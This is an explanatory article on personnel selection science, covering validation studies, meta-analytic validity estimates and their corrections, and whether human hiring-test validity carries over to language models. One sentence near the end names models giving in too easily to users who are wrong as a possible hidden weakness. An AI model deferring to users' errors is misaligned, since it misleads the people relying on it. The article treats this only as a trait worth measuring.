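# What personnel selection science says about inferring AI job competence from human hiring tests

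## What hiring tests are and how they are shown to work

A hiring test is a standard procedure employers use to choose among applicants, such as a test of reasoning or job knowledge, a structured interview, or a trial piece of work. Employers trust these tests because people who score high on a good one tend to do the job better than people who score low. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take many of the same tests, and some have passed. One might therefore infer that a model that scores high will do the job well, because people who score high tend to.

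The first premise is a finding about people. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study behavior at work, have gathered evidence for it over many decades. How far the inference can go depends a good deal on what they measured and whom they studied.

### From job analysis to validation study

Before anyone writes a hiring test, a psychologist does a job analysis, which records what the work consists of, which knowledge, skills and abilities it takes, and what counts as doing it well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that screen human applicants, puts this step first because it determines what the test should predict. Under the US Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), any validity study should likewise be based on a review of information about the job. The status of such federal guidance is now in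 doubt. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. The profession also has its own standards, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) maintains. The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018.

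Once the job is described, the psychologist chooses a test and a criterion. The criterion is the outcome the test should predict. It is usually a supervisor's rating of job performance, though researchers have also used output, sales, earnings and training grades. The psychologist then runs a validation study, collecting test scores and criterion scores for the same group of people and checking whether the two are correlated.

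*Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), a review for the US National Research Council, describes a test that Campion built in 1972 for maintenance mechanics at a food processing company. It had four tasks: mounting pulleys and belts, taking apart and repairing a gearbox, installing and aligning a motor, and pressing a bushing (a metal sleeve) into a sprocket and widening the hole to fit a shaft. The mechanics also took several paper-and-pencil tests, and their supervisors evaluated their use of tools, their accuracy and their overall mechanical ability. Scores on the hands-on test correlated with all three evaluations, but none of the correlations for the paper-and-pencil tests were statistically significant.

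A poor criterion can spoil a study like this. Smith also describes a 1971 study by Inskeep, in which sewing machine operators took three tests that closely copied the movements of shirt-making. The criterion was each operator's piece-rate earnings. The correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08, so the tests did not predict earnings despite their close resemblance to the job. Inskeep gave no explanation. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor criterion, but the study cannot show whether the fault lay with the criterion or the tests.

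Psychologists run validation studies in two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later measure the job performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and collect performance data on them at about the same time. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies, are concurrent.

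The predictive design resembles a real hiring decision, but the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the test helped screen them out, few low scorers are left to study, and this narrower spread of scores, called range restriction, lowers the correlation. Sackett and colleagues argue that the effect can be large in predictive studies and is usually small in concurrent ones. Concurrent studies have a different weakness, since the people taking the test already know the work and no job depends on their scores. In both designs, only people an employer was willing to hire have performance scores.

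### The validity coefficient

The main result of a validation study is a single number, the validity coefficient: the correlation, across a group of people, between test scores and the criterion. To calculate it, take each person's test score and express it as a distance from the group's average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). Do the same for performance. Multiply the two numbers for each person, then average the products over everyone:

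*r* = average of (*z*<sub>test</sub> × *z*<sub>performance</sub>)

The result runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who score above average on the test are mostly above average on the job too. On a chart with one dot per person, a correlation of 0 looks like a shapeless cloud and a correlation of 1 looks like a straight line. At 0.3, the cloud has a slight upward tilt that is easy to miss by eye. The table converts these values into forecasts, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

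| Correlation | Expected performance of a person one standard deviation above average on the test | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 standard deviations above average | about 60% |
| 1 | 1 standard deviation above average | 100% |

The middle row is the realistic one. Even structured interviews, the best of the common hiring tests in Sackett and colleagues' figures, have an average correlation of only 0.42 with job performance. At 0.3, test scores account for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared), and the spread in performance among people with identical scores is only about 5% smaller than in the whole group. An employer who fills hundreds of posts can profit from odds of 60 to 40, but those odds are a weak basis for judging one applicant.

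The coefficient also describes a group, so a single test taker, human or machine, does not have one. Nor does it depend on the level of the scores. Adding twenty points to everyone's test result, or halving everyone's performance, would not change the correlation. With it, an employer can judge from the scores who in the group is likely to do better than whom, but not how high a score is high enough. Forecasting performance from a score requires the line that relates the two in the group studied. Applying that line to someone outside the group requires a further assumption, part of which psychologists study as measurement invariance.

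### Content, constructs and criteria

Correlation with a criterion is one of three traditional kinds of evidence for a hiring test. Another is evidence from content, which rests on the match between the test and the job. If the job analysis shows that a clerk spends the day writing business letters, there is good reason to think a test in which applicants write such letters is relevant, even before anyone has computed a correlation.

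Evidence from constructs is less direct. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. The psychologist has to show that the test measures the construct and that the job calls for it. The classic method for showing that a test measures a construct comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains its logic. A new test of reasoning should rank people much as other tests of reasoning do (convergent validity), and should agree less with tests of something else, such as sociability (discriminant validity). It is also worth checking whether two tests agree merely because they share a format, since two multiple-choice tests can correlate because some people are good at multiple choice.

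How much of each kind an employer needs depends on how the test will be used. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, drawing on work by Binning and Barrett from 1989, treats validation as an argument that links the job, the test, the criterion and the decision. On this view, someone has to make the argument again whenever the test is used for another job or another kind of applicant. A job knowledge test may be excellent for choosing among experienced electricians but is no use for choosing apprentices who will learn the trade after they are hired.

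### Signs and samples

In 1968 Wernimont and Campbell drew a distinction that psychologists still use. They complained that their field treated tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways", and proposed treating them as samples of behavior instead. A reasoning test for bookkeepers is a sign. Bookkeepers don't complete number series at work, so an employer has to infer a trait from the score, and then infer from the trait how well the applicant will keep books. Campion's gearbox test was a sample. It let an employer predict behavior from behavior of the same sort, and the best predictor of future performance is past performance. Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to look through an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires. If the history had none, they advised setting up a work sample, a test in which the applicant performs part of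 the job.

Sackett and colleagues found that tests made for a particular job, such as structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples, predict performance better on average than general measures of ability or personality.

It is less clear why work samples predict well. Smith goes through several explanations, most of them from a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino. The simplest is that the test resembles the job point for point. But a complex task may also call on several aptitudes at once, in combinations that separate tests miss, or bring out a person's working habits. It may also pick out people with experience, since a mechanic who repairs the test gearbox well has probably repaired others. Gordon and Kleinman, who studied police recruits in 1976, suggested that a test that looks like the job may motivate the people who want the job. On some of these accounts, the score predicts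 job performance partly because it reflects the applicant's past or interests, and not only because it measures the quality of the finished task.

Making a test more like the job can make a high correlation misleading. In a 1982 review that Smith discusses, Robertson and Kandola found some very high correlations where researchers had used a second, longer work sample as the criterion, with a median of 0.75 for one type of test. They warned that such figures may reflect reliability, the consistency of a measurement, more than validity. The correlations showed that one job-like test predicted another, but not that it predicted performance on the job itself.

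### Maximum and typical performance

Applicants try hard on hiring tests, but employees don't try equally hard every day at work. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished maximum performance from typical performance, and *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) explains and tests that distinction. Maximum performance is what a worker can do. It appears when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only for a short time. Typical performance is what a worker will do day to day, over a long period, with no such instruction and little thought of being watched. The two are ends of a scale, and on this theory motivation accounts for the difference between them.

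Klehe and Anderson had 138 students look up prices on two hardware retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Eight others left because they found the task dull or tiring. Under maximum conditions, the students put in more effort, and their performance depended less on differences in the direction and level of effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill, much as the theory predicts. In 1993, DuBois and colleagues had found that general mental ability predicted supermarket cashiers' top speed slightly better than their usual speed.

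Most hiring tests measure something close to a person's maximum performance, while a supervisor's rating usually covers months of ordinary work. That mismatch is probably one reason validity coefficients are so far below 1.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. The user supplies text and the model replies with text. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each to choose the next.

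Developers compare models using benchmarks, which Desai and colleagues define as datasets paired with scoring metrics. Public leaderboards rank the models by score, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that these rankings inform what organizations buy. To that extent, a benchmark already serves as a hiring test. It also resembles one in form, with standard questions, standard scoring and a ranking of the test takers. Researchers tend to read the scores much as employers do. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities, so a high score on mathematics problems is treated as an ability to reason mathematically.

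Benchmarks usually lack a validation study. Zhu analyzed twelve of them, four of which stand in for paid professional work or work with tools, but had no outside measure of performance to compare the scores with. Zhu could therefore test only how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. That is a reasonable question, but answering it leaves the same gap that Robertson and Kandola pointed out in 1982.

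Evidence from constructs is thin as well. Zhu cites a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. Desai and colleagues write that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this sense. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A buyer who needs a model that reasons well therefore cannot put much trust in a leaderboard's "reasoning" label.

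With an AI model, it is also harder to identify what was tested. A human applicant who takes the test is the same person who later does the job. The leaderboard that Zhu studied listed 548 configurations, each a base model with a particular reasoning or effort setting, so one model could appear several times with different scores. A company that deploys the model as an agent, with the company's own instructions and tools, creates a configuration that may not be on the leaderboard.

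## Meta-analyses of how well hiring tests predict job performance in people

A single validation study is usually too small to establish how well a test predicts job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that the usual study covered 40 to 70 employees. With 50 employees and a true correlation of 0.3 between test scores and job performance, chance alone can produce a result anywhere from almost 0 to a little above 0.5. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter found that most of the variation in results between studies came from small samples and other statistical artifacts. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had attributed it to differences between jobs that were too subtle for a job analysis to detect, and had concluded that a test might work for clerks at one firm and fail for clerks at another. Schmidt,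 Hunter and their colleagues then developed ways to pool the studies and correct the average for known sources of error.

### Two sets of estimates

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 article summarizes 85 years of research on how well 19 hiring methods predict job performance. It became the field's standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023. In 2022 a team led by Paul Sackett revised the figures and lowered most of them. The table gives both sets of corrected validities for four common tests, as Sackett and colleagues reported them in 2023.

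| Hiring test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation between studies (2022) | Lower 80% credibility value (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The last two columns show how much validity varies between settings. About nine settings in ten should have a validity above the lower credibility value. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer who expects the average of 0.42 may get a much lower validity. Some of the variation probably reflects quality, since some firms train their interviewers better than others. Some comes from how studies define "overall performance", which may or may not include helpfulness to colleagues. Sackett and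 colleagues suggest that a cautious employer look at the low end as well as the average. At the low end, structured interviews do worse than empirically keyed biodata, a questionnaire about the applicant's past that psychologists score based on which answers went with good performance. Biodata has a lower average validity, at 0.38, but its lower credibility value is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews.

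Employers also tend to combine tests, and the new figures lower the validity of combinations much less than that of single tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of up to five common methods. The average was 0.51 with the older figures and 0.47 with the new ones.

The estimates fell for different reasons. Range restriction, the subject of much of the later argument, cannot explain the drop for work samples or job knowledge tests, because Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to correct either figure for it. The work sample estimate fell because the data changed. The earlier figure of 0.54 came from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter that contains no record of the studies behind it. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) reviewed the literature again and counted only tests in which people carried out real tasks resembling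 those of the job. This stricter rule excluded written knowledge tests and exercises in which people described what they would do.

They also excluded two kinds of inflated result. In some early studies, researchers had compared only the top and bottom thirds of the workers, which exaggerates a correlation. In others, the person who rated job performance had also run the work sample or knew the scores. Six correlations of this second kind averaged 0.69. The correlations they kept averaged 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable ratings. Only one of the correlations they kept came from a study of job applicants, so nearly everything known about work samples concerns people who already had the job. Roth and colleagues could not correct for range restriction, so 0.33 may be somewhat low.

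Schmidt and Hunter took the 0.51 for cognitive ability tests from an analysis that Hunter did for the US Department of Labor, covering more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. It is the average for jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of all jobs. In the same data, the figure was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 for unskilled jobs. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) point out in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* that Hunter's overall average for job performance was 0.45. The usual comparison of 0.51 with 0.31 therefore slightly overstates the drop, because 0.51 is for medium-complexity jobs and 0.31 is an average for jobs in general.

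### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Two supervisors who rate the same employees often disagree. The correlation between their ratings is the interrater reliability, and a recent meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite put it at 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for other jobs. No test can predict one supervisor's quirks, so the observed correlation understates how closely test scores track performance itself. To correct for this, divide by the square root of the reliability, written *r*<sub>yy</sub>:

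*r*<sub>corrected</sub> = *r*<sub>observed</sub> / √*r*<sub>yy</sub>

The less reliable the ratings, the larger the corrected validity. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 / √0.46 = 0.44 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.46, and 0.30 / √0.61 = 0.38 if the reliability is 0.61. Sackett and colleagues therefore warn that the higher of two reliability estimates is the cautious choice, not the lower. They consider an average of the two a good option when both are equally credible.

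The reliability value used to correct validity estimates can change how hiring tests rank. Assessment centers put candidates, mostly for management jobs, through a series of simulated tasks. In 2022, Sackett's team estimated their validity at 0.29, using a reliability of 0.60 for job performance ratings. When the team used the managerial value of 0.46 with the same data, the estimate rose to 0.33, and assessment centers moved from eighth place to a tie with work samples for fourth.

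The result also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. One supervisor's ratings of an employee on ten different scales usually agree closely, but that doesn't show whether a second supervisor would agree with them. Output counts don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but a single week's count can be unusual. Salgado and Moscoso cite work on jobs without piece rates in which the reliability of output records was 0.55 for one week, 0.83 for four weeks and 0.97 for thirty.

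The formula corrects only for random disagreement between supervisors. If every supervisor in a firm favors talkative employees, their ratings will share that bias, and it will remain in the corrected figure. The figure also refers to performance measured without error, which no employer ever sees. It is therefore the right figure for studying how test scores relate to performance, but too high for predicting how a particular supervisor will rate employees in next year's review.

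### Correcting for range restriction

Analysts make the correction for range restriction second, because the reliability estimate itself usually comes from people the employer has already hired. They need the standard deviation of test scores among applicants and the standard deviation among the employees in the study. Call the first divided by the second *U*. The simplest formula, known as Thorndike's Case II, is:

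*r*<sub>corrected</sub> = *U* *r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) *r*²)

If employees' scores vary as much as applicants' do, *U* is 1 and the correction changes nothing. Researchers often report the inverse ratio, *u*, so a smaller *u* means more restriction. The correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.33 when *u* is 0.90, and to 0.42 when *u* is 0.67.

Case II assumes that the employer hired on the test score alone, which almost never happens. Employers usually also use interviews, references or a manager's hunch. The restriction is then indirect, and correcting for it requires more complex formulas and more information.

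Sackett's team disputed where the ratios came from, not any of these formulas. A predictive study can supply the applicants' standard deviation, but a concurrent study has no applicants. Meta-analysts therefore took the average ratio from the few studies that reported one, mostly predictive studies, and applied it to the whole collection, most of which was concurrent studies.

In a concurrent study, the employer chose the staff by some other method, often years earlier. That earlier selection narrows the spread of scores on the new test only to the extent that the test correlates with the old method. Suppose an employer takes the top 30% of applicants on an interview, and scores follow a bell curve. If the interview correlates 0.5 with a reasoning test, the hired group's reasoning scores will still have 90% of the applicants' spread. With a correlation of 0.7 they will have 80%, and with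 0.9 they will have 64%. Sackett and colleagues argue that different kinds of hiring test rarely correlate above 0.5, and that the narrowing in most concurrent studies is therefore slight. Where they had no sound basis for estimating the narrowing, they made no correction, because they preferred an estimate slightly too low to one far too high. Some practitioners were relieved by the lower estimates, since they had never been able to reproduce the older, larger values in their own firms.

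### The dispute over cognitive ability tests

Range restriction matters most for the cognitive ability figure. Applying the formula to 0.31 with Hunter's ratio, a *u* of 0.67, gives 0.44, almost exactly Hunter's average for all jobs. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether 0.67 was right.

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from hundreds of occupations who had taken the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery and used the spread of their scores to estimate the spread among applicants. The pooled spread was about 50% larger than the average spread within a single study. Cucina and Hayes defend this choice in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*. They argue that the whole workforce was a reasonable stand-in for the applicants because state employment offices used the battery to steer unemployed people toward jobs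 of all kinds.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues report two reanalyses in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*. In the first, they applied Hunter's method to a newer set of studies of the same battery, about as large as the old one, and reduced the pooled spread by 10% because applicants for one job vary a little less than the workforce does. The estimated spread among applicants was then only 6% larger than the spread among employees. In the second, they applied the same 10% adjustment to the *u* (employee spread divided by applicant spread) that Salgado and Moscoso had obtained from hundreds of the original technical reports. Their *u* was 0.77, compared with Hunter's 0.67, and the adjustment raises it to 0.86. With that ratio, a correlation of 0.30 rises to 0.34, rather than the 0.42 that Hunter's ratio gives. The same correction would raise Sackett's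 own estimate of 0.31 to about 0.35, so 0.31 looks more like a lower bound than a best estimate for the older data.

Other researchers think Hunter corrected too little. Salgado and Moscoso describe a 2008 reanalysis in which Schmidt and colleagues used a formula for indirect range restriction, which raised the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.56 to 0.68 for highly complex jobs and from 0.39 to 0.50 for simple ones. These old data can thus yield either a modest correlation or a very large one, depending on what researchers assume about untested applicants.

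Ones and Viswesvaran reject the premise that concurrent studies suffer less range restriction than predictive ones. Less restriction should produce higher observed correlations, but they cite research in which cognitive tests did about equally well in both designs. Cucina and Hayes likewise cite a large 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs, in which correlations averaged 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. Sackett and colleagues reply that such comparisons mix predictive studies in which the employer used the test to hire with those in which the researcher tested applicants or new employees and the employer ignored the scores. A 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues reported the two kinds separately. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer did not use the scores to hire, and 0.26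 in those where it did. We would expect this pattern if Sackett and colleagues are right, though the studies may have differed in other ways too.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to treating all tests alike. They report average *u* values in the 0.90s for personality measures but in the 0.70s for cognitive tests. They add that a concurrent study cannot meet the demand for credible applicant data, because by definition it has none. They would instead take the spread in a national norm group of applicants and adjust it downward, which they consider better than assuming no restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the assumptions, arguing that correlations as high as 0.90 between a test and an employer's actual basis for hiring are not implausible, and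 that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. In the interview example above, a correlation of 0.90 and a hiring rate of 30% would give a *u* of 0.64, close to Hunter's.

In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett's team replied that they favor correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that severe restriction can occur in concurrent studies but doubt that it was common in the ones they reviewed. Neither side can check this for most of the older studies, because the original researchers did not record how the employees were hired.

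### Cognitive ability tests since 2000

Newer data have less of this problem. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), coauthored by Sackett, pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings in all the studies and for range restriction in the predictive ones raised it to 0.22. The corrected values had a standard deviation of 0.11, so the correlation is between roughly 0.08 and 0.36 in the middle 80% of settings.

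Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that the sample of studies was biased. They suggested that once psychologists had agreed that ability tests work, researchers may have published mainly contrary findings, or studies meant to show that a new test improves predictions made with an ability test. Sackett and colleagues then gathered more studies, including unpublished ones from consultants. They found no difference in validity between studies meant to show a new test's added value and other studies, or between the consultants' studies and the published ones.

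Thinking may still matter at work despite the small correlation. Sackett and colleagues suggest that supervisors' ratings now cover more teamwork and other interpersonal behavior, which ability predicts less well. Cucina and Hayes find the decline paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability used to predict best in complex jobs. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer an explanation that fits both observations. They examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found a steep fall, with and without corrections. They attribute the fall to education, because as more employers ask for degrees, applicants for a given job have become more alike in ability before anyone tests them. They found that the correction for range restriction is now minimal in about three-quarters of cases.

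If they are right, an ability test may predict little in a modern applicant pool even where the work demands a lot of ability, because the weakest candidates never apply. Sackett's group would then be right about what an employer can expect from a test today, but a low coefficient would still be poor evidence that ability is unimportant, as the critics argue.

Kulikowski objected in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that the revised average ignores job complexity. Six critics, including Oh, Ones, Viswesvaran, Cucina and Hayes, then jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, September 2025), which affirms the evidence for using the tests in hiring and admissions. The two sides still disagree about how much range restriction affected the older studies and what analysts should do when the amount is unknown. The estimate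 of 0.22 rests on the most relevant data for predicting supervisors' ratings in present-day hiring.

### Ratings, hands-on tests and full effort

Cucina and Hayes also argue that supervisors' ratings are an incomplete record of how well people do the core tasks of a job, a problem no correction can resolve. In meta-analyses they cite, four kinds of reasoning test had corrected validities of 0.17 to 0.31 for predicting supervisors' ratings and 0.43 to 0.62 for predicting performance in work simulations. Across six studies with 2,991 people, simulation scores and supervisors' ratings correlated only about 0.20 before correction, so a test can predict one well and the other poorly.

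The gap was even wider in the US Army's Project A, a very large research program of the 1980s. Corrected for range restriction, cognitive ability correlated 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency but 0.15 with a measure drawn from ratings alone. However, the proficiency score included written knowledge tests, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. Cucina and Hayes reanalyzed older data that provide a cleaner comparison, in which the criterion was either a hands-on performance test or a rating. Corrected for unreliability only, the average correlation was 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with ratings. They also report an odd result from another large dataset, in which reasoning scores had a validity of 0.27 for predicting how well people shot a handgun at a stationary target, higher than this century's estimates for overall job performance.

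Sackett and colleagues attribute part of the gap to effort. A soldier repairing a radio while an examiner checks each step will probably try hard, so the test measures something near maximum performance, whereas a supervisor's rating reflects typical performance. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only maximum performance. Researchers often tell participants that their scores will be used only for research, which may reduce their effort. Personality measures also predicted the Army's proficiency scores at least as well as they predicted its ratings.

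Typical and maximum performance are related, but not closely. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the available studies and estimated the correlation at 0.42. On that estimate, workers who are one standard deviation above the mean at full effort would average 0.42 standard deviations above it from day to day. The correlation varied with task complexity, how researchers measured performance, and the study setting. Ability was more strongly related to maximum performance, as the theory predicts. A test's validity should therefore differ depending on whether an employer wants to predict what workers can do at full effort or what they do from day to day.

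### What a high score forecasts

Suppose an applicant scores two standard deviations above the mean, better than about 98% of applicants. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant's expected performance is 2*r* standard deviations above average. The actual result will vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The chance of above-average performance is then:

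P(above average) = Φ(2*r* / √(1 − *r*²))

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. At *r* = 0.33, the value inside the brackets is 0.66 / 0.944 = 0.70, and 76% of the curve lies below that.

| Corrected validity | Source of the figure | Expected performance | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | cognitive ability, 1998 | 1.02 standard deviations above average | 88% |
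| 0.33 | work samples, 2022 | 0.66 standard deviations above average | 76% |
| 0.22 | cognitive ability, studies since 2000 | 0.44 standard deviations above average | 67% |

On the lowest of these figures, one in three applicants with an outstanding score would perform below average. The variation in validity between settings matters just as much. An applicant with the same outstanding score on a structured interview has a 64% chance of performing above average where the interview's validity is 0.18, and a 96% chance where it is 0.66.

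Schmidt and Hunter estimate how much a test raises output for an employer who hires many people. They multiply the test's validity by the hired group's average test score, in standard deviations, and by the standard deviation of output, which they put at 32% of average output for skilled work. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants, the group's average score is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.33, these hires would produce about 12% more than people hired at random, compared with about 8% more at a validity of 0.22.

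All of that gain comes from differences between applicants. Schmidt and Hunter point out that if every applicant would perform equally well, whether superbly or hopelessly, it would not matter whom the employer chose, and no hiring test would have any practical value. The figures in these meta-analyses are also relative. They describe how differences in test scores correlate with differences in performance among human applicants and employees.

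## What must hold for a test's validity to carry over to a language model

A validity coefficient measures how strongly test scores correlate with job performance in people, but it doesn't show why. An employer can rely on that correlation in a new group of test takers only if whatever produces it in people is also present in that group.

### Why ability tests predict performance in people

John Hunter published the standard explanation for cognitive ability tests in 1983. He pooled 14 studies with data on workers' cognitive ability, job knowledge and job performance, and applied path analysis, a method that splits a correlation into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. Most of the link between ability and performance ran through job knowledge. In 1986 Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge added length of experience, using data from four military jobs, and found that experience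 also helped mainly by adding to job knowledge. The account has this form:

ability → faster learning → more job knowledge → better performance

An hour-long number series test can predict how well someone will keep books because a person who does well on it will probably learn the firm's accounts sooner and remember more of the rules. Path analysis assumes the direction of causation and cannot prove it, but the assumed direction is plausible.

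Human abilities also tend to correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests. A person's score on a test of one ability therefore provides some information about their untested abilities.

An employer cannot take either mechanism for granted in a language model. Most of a model's job knowledge comes from training, before any employer uses it. Developers normally fix the model's parameters at release, so a year of ordinary use does not teach it the job as a year of practice teaches an apprentice. It can read a manual or notes from earlier tasks, but an employer would need evidence that its reasoning score predicts how well it uses them. A model's abilities also may not go together as they do in people, who acquire theirs through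 broadly similar bodies, childhoods and schools. A model learns from text and from tasks its developer chose, and the developer can train heavily for one ability and neglect another.

### An ability the test leaves out

A small invented example shows how much can depend on an untested ability. Let *T* be the score on a hiring test made of short, self-contained problems. Let *U* be an ability that the employer doesn't test, such as keeping a long piece of work consistent from start to finish. Both are in standard deviations from the human average, and in people they correlate 0.4. Performance on the job is:

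performance = 0.1*T* + 0.5*U* + noise

The noise stands for luck and everything else, and its size is such that performance also has a standard deviation of 1. The job depends much more on *U* than on *T*. The test still has a respectable validity, because people who score high on *T* tend to be good at *U* as well:

validity = 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30

Of that 0.30, only 0.10 comes from the tested ability and the other 0.20 through *U*. An employer who runs a validation study can see only the total.

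People with *T* = +2 average 0.4 × 2 = +0.8 on *U*, so their expected performance is (0.1 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = +0.6. The usual forecast, validity times score, gives the same figure. A model with the same test score but *U* = −2 has an expected performance of (0.1 × 2) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.8.

| Test taker | *T* | *U* | Expected performance | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
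| Person | +2 | unknown, +0.8 on average | +0.6 | 74% |
| Model weak in *U* | +2 | −2 | −0.8 | 17% |
| Model strong in *U* | +2 | +2 | +1.2 | 92% |

The test measured *T* correctly in all three rows. The forecast for the person was reasonable because it included a guess about *U* based on how abilities correlate in people. The same guess is 2.8 standard deviations too high for the model weak in *U*. It is too low for the model strong in *U*, so an employer who used the human forecast would underrate that model.

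A validation study on people would not reveal this, because only about one in 900 people with *T* = +2 has a *U* of −2 or lower, and the usual study covers 40 to 70 employees. Raising the model's score on the same test would hardly help, because with *U* at −2 it would need *T* = +10 to reach average performance.

How badly the forecast fails depends on the numbers. If the job required only *T*, a weakness in *U* would do no harm. If the performance equation is the same for both groups, the human forecast is right on average for models under one exact condition:

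average *U* at a given *T*, among models = average *U* at that *T*, among people

Nobody can check this condition without measuring *U* or performance itself. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, suggest several candidates for *U*. They argue that a model can do well on tasks even if its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, it gives in too easily to users who are wrong, or it loses track of where its information came from. They propose measuring these traits but do not estimate how common the weaknesses are.

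### Measurement invariance

The example took for granted that *T* measures the same ability in a model as in a person, which is a separate assumption. Psychologists call the condition measurement invariance. It holds when test takers with the same level of a construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to language models, starting from a simple equation for the score on a single test item:

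*X*<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here *X*<sub>i</sub> is the score on item *i*, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test taker's level of the construct. The intercept α<sub>i</sub> is the expected score when ξ is zero, so a higher intercept means an easier item. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which the expected score rises when ξ goes up by one, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Because one construct accounts for everything except the noise, this is a one-factor equation. Sühr and colleagues take their formal definition of invariance from Meredith (1993):

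*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

*F* is the distribution of scores and *g* is the group. The equation means that once we know a test taker's level of the construct, knowing their group doesn't help predict their score. In the one-factor case, the intercepts, loadings and distribution of the noise must be the same in both groups.

Suppose a person of average ability has an expected score of 0.5 on an item (the intercept), and each standard deviation of ability adds 0.2 (the loading). A person two standard deviations above average then has an expected score of 0.9. If the intercept is 0.9 for a model, perhaps because its training text contained many similar items, a model of average ability also has an expected score of 0.9. An employer who compares that score with human norms will place the model two standard deviations above average.

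The loading was the same for both in that example. Psychologists call equal loadings metric invariance, a weaker condition under which intercepts and noise can still differ. Under metric invariance, a gap between two models' expected scores reflects the same difference in ability as an equal gap between two people's. Metric invariance is not enough to support a claim such as "better than 90% of applicants", which places a model on the human scale.

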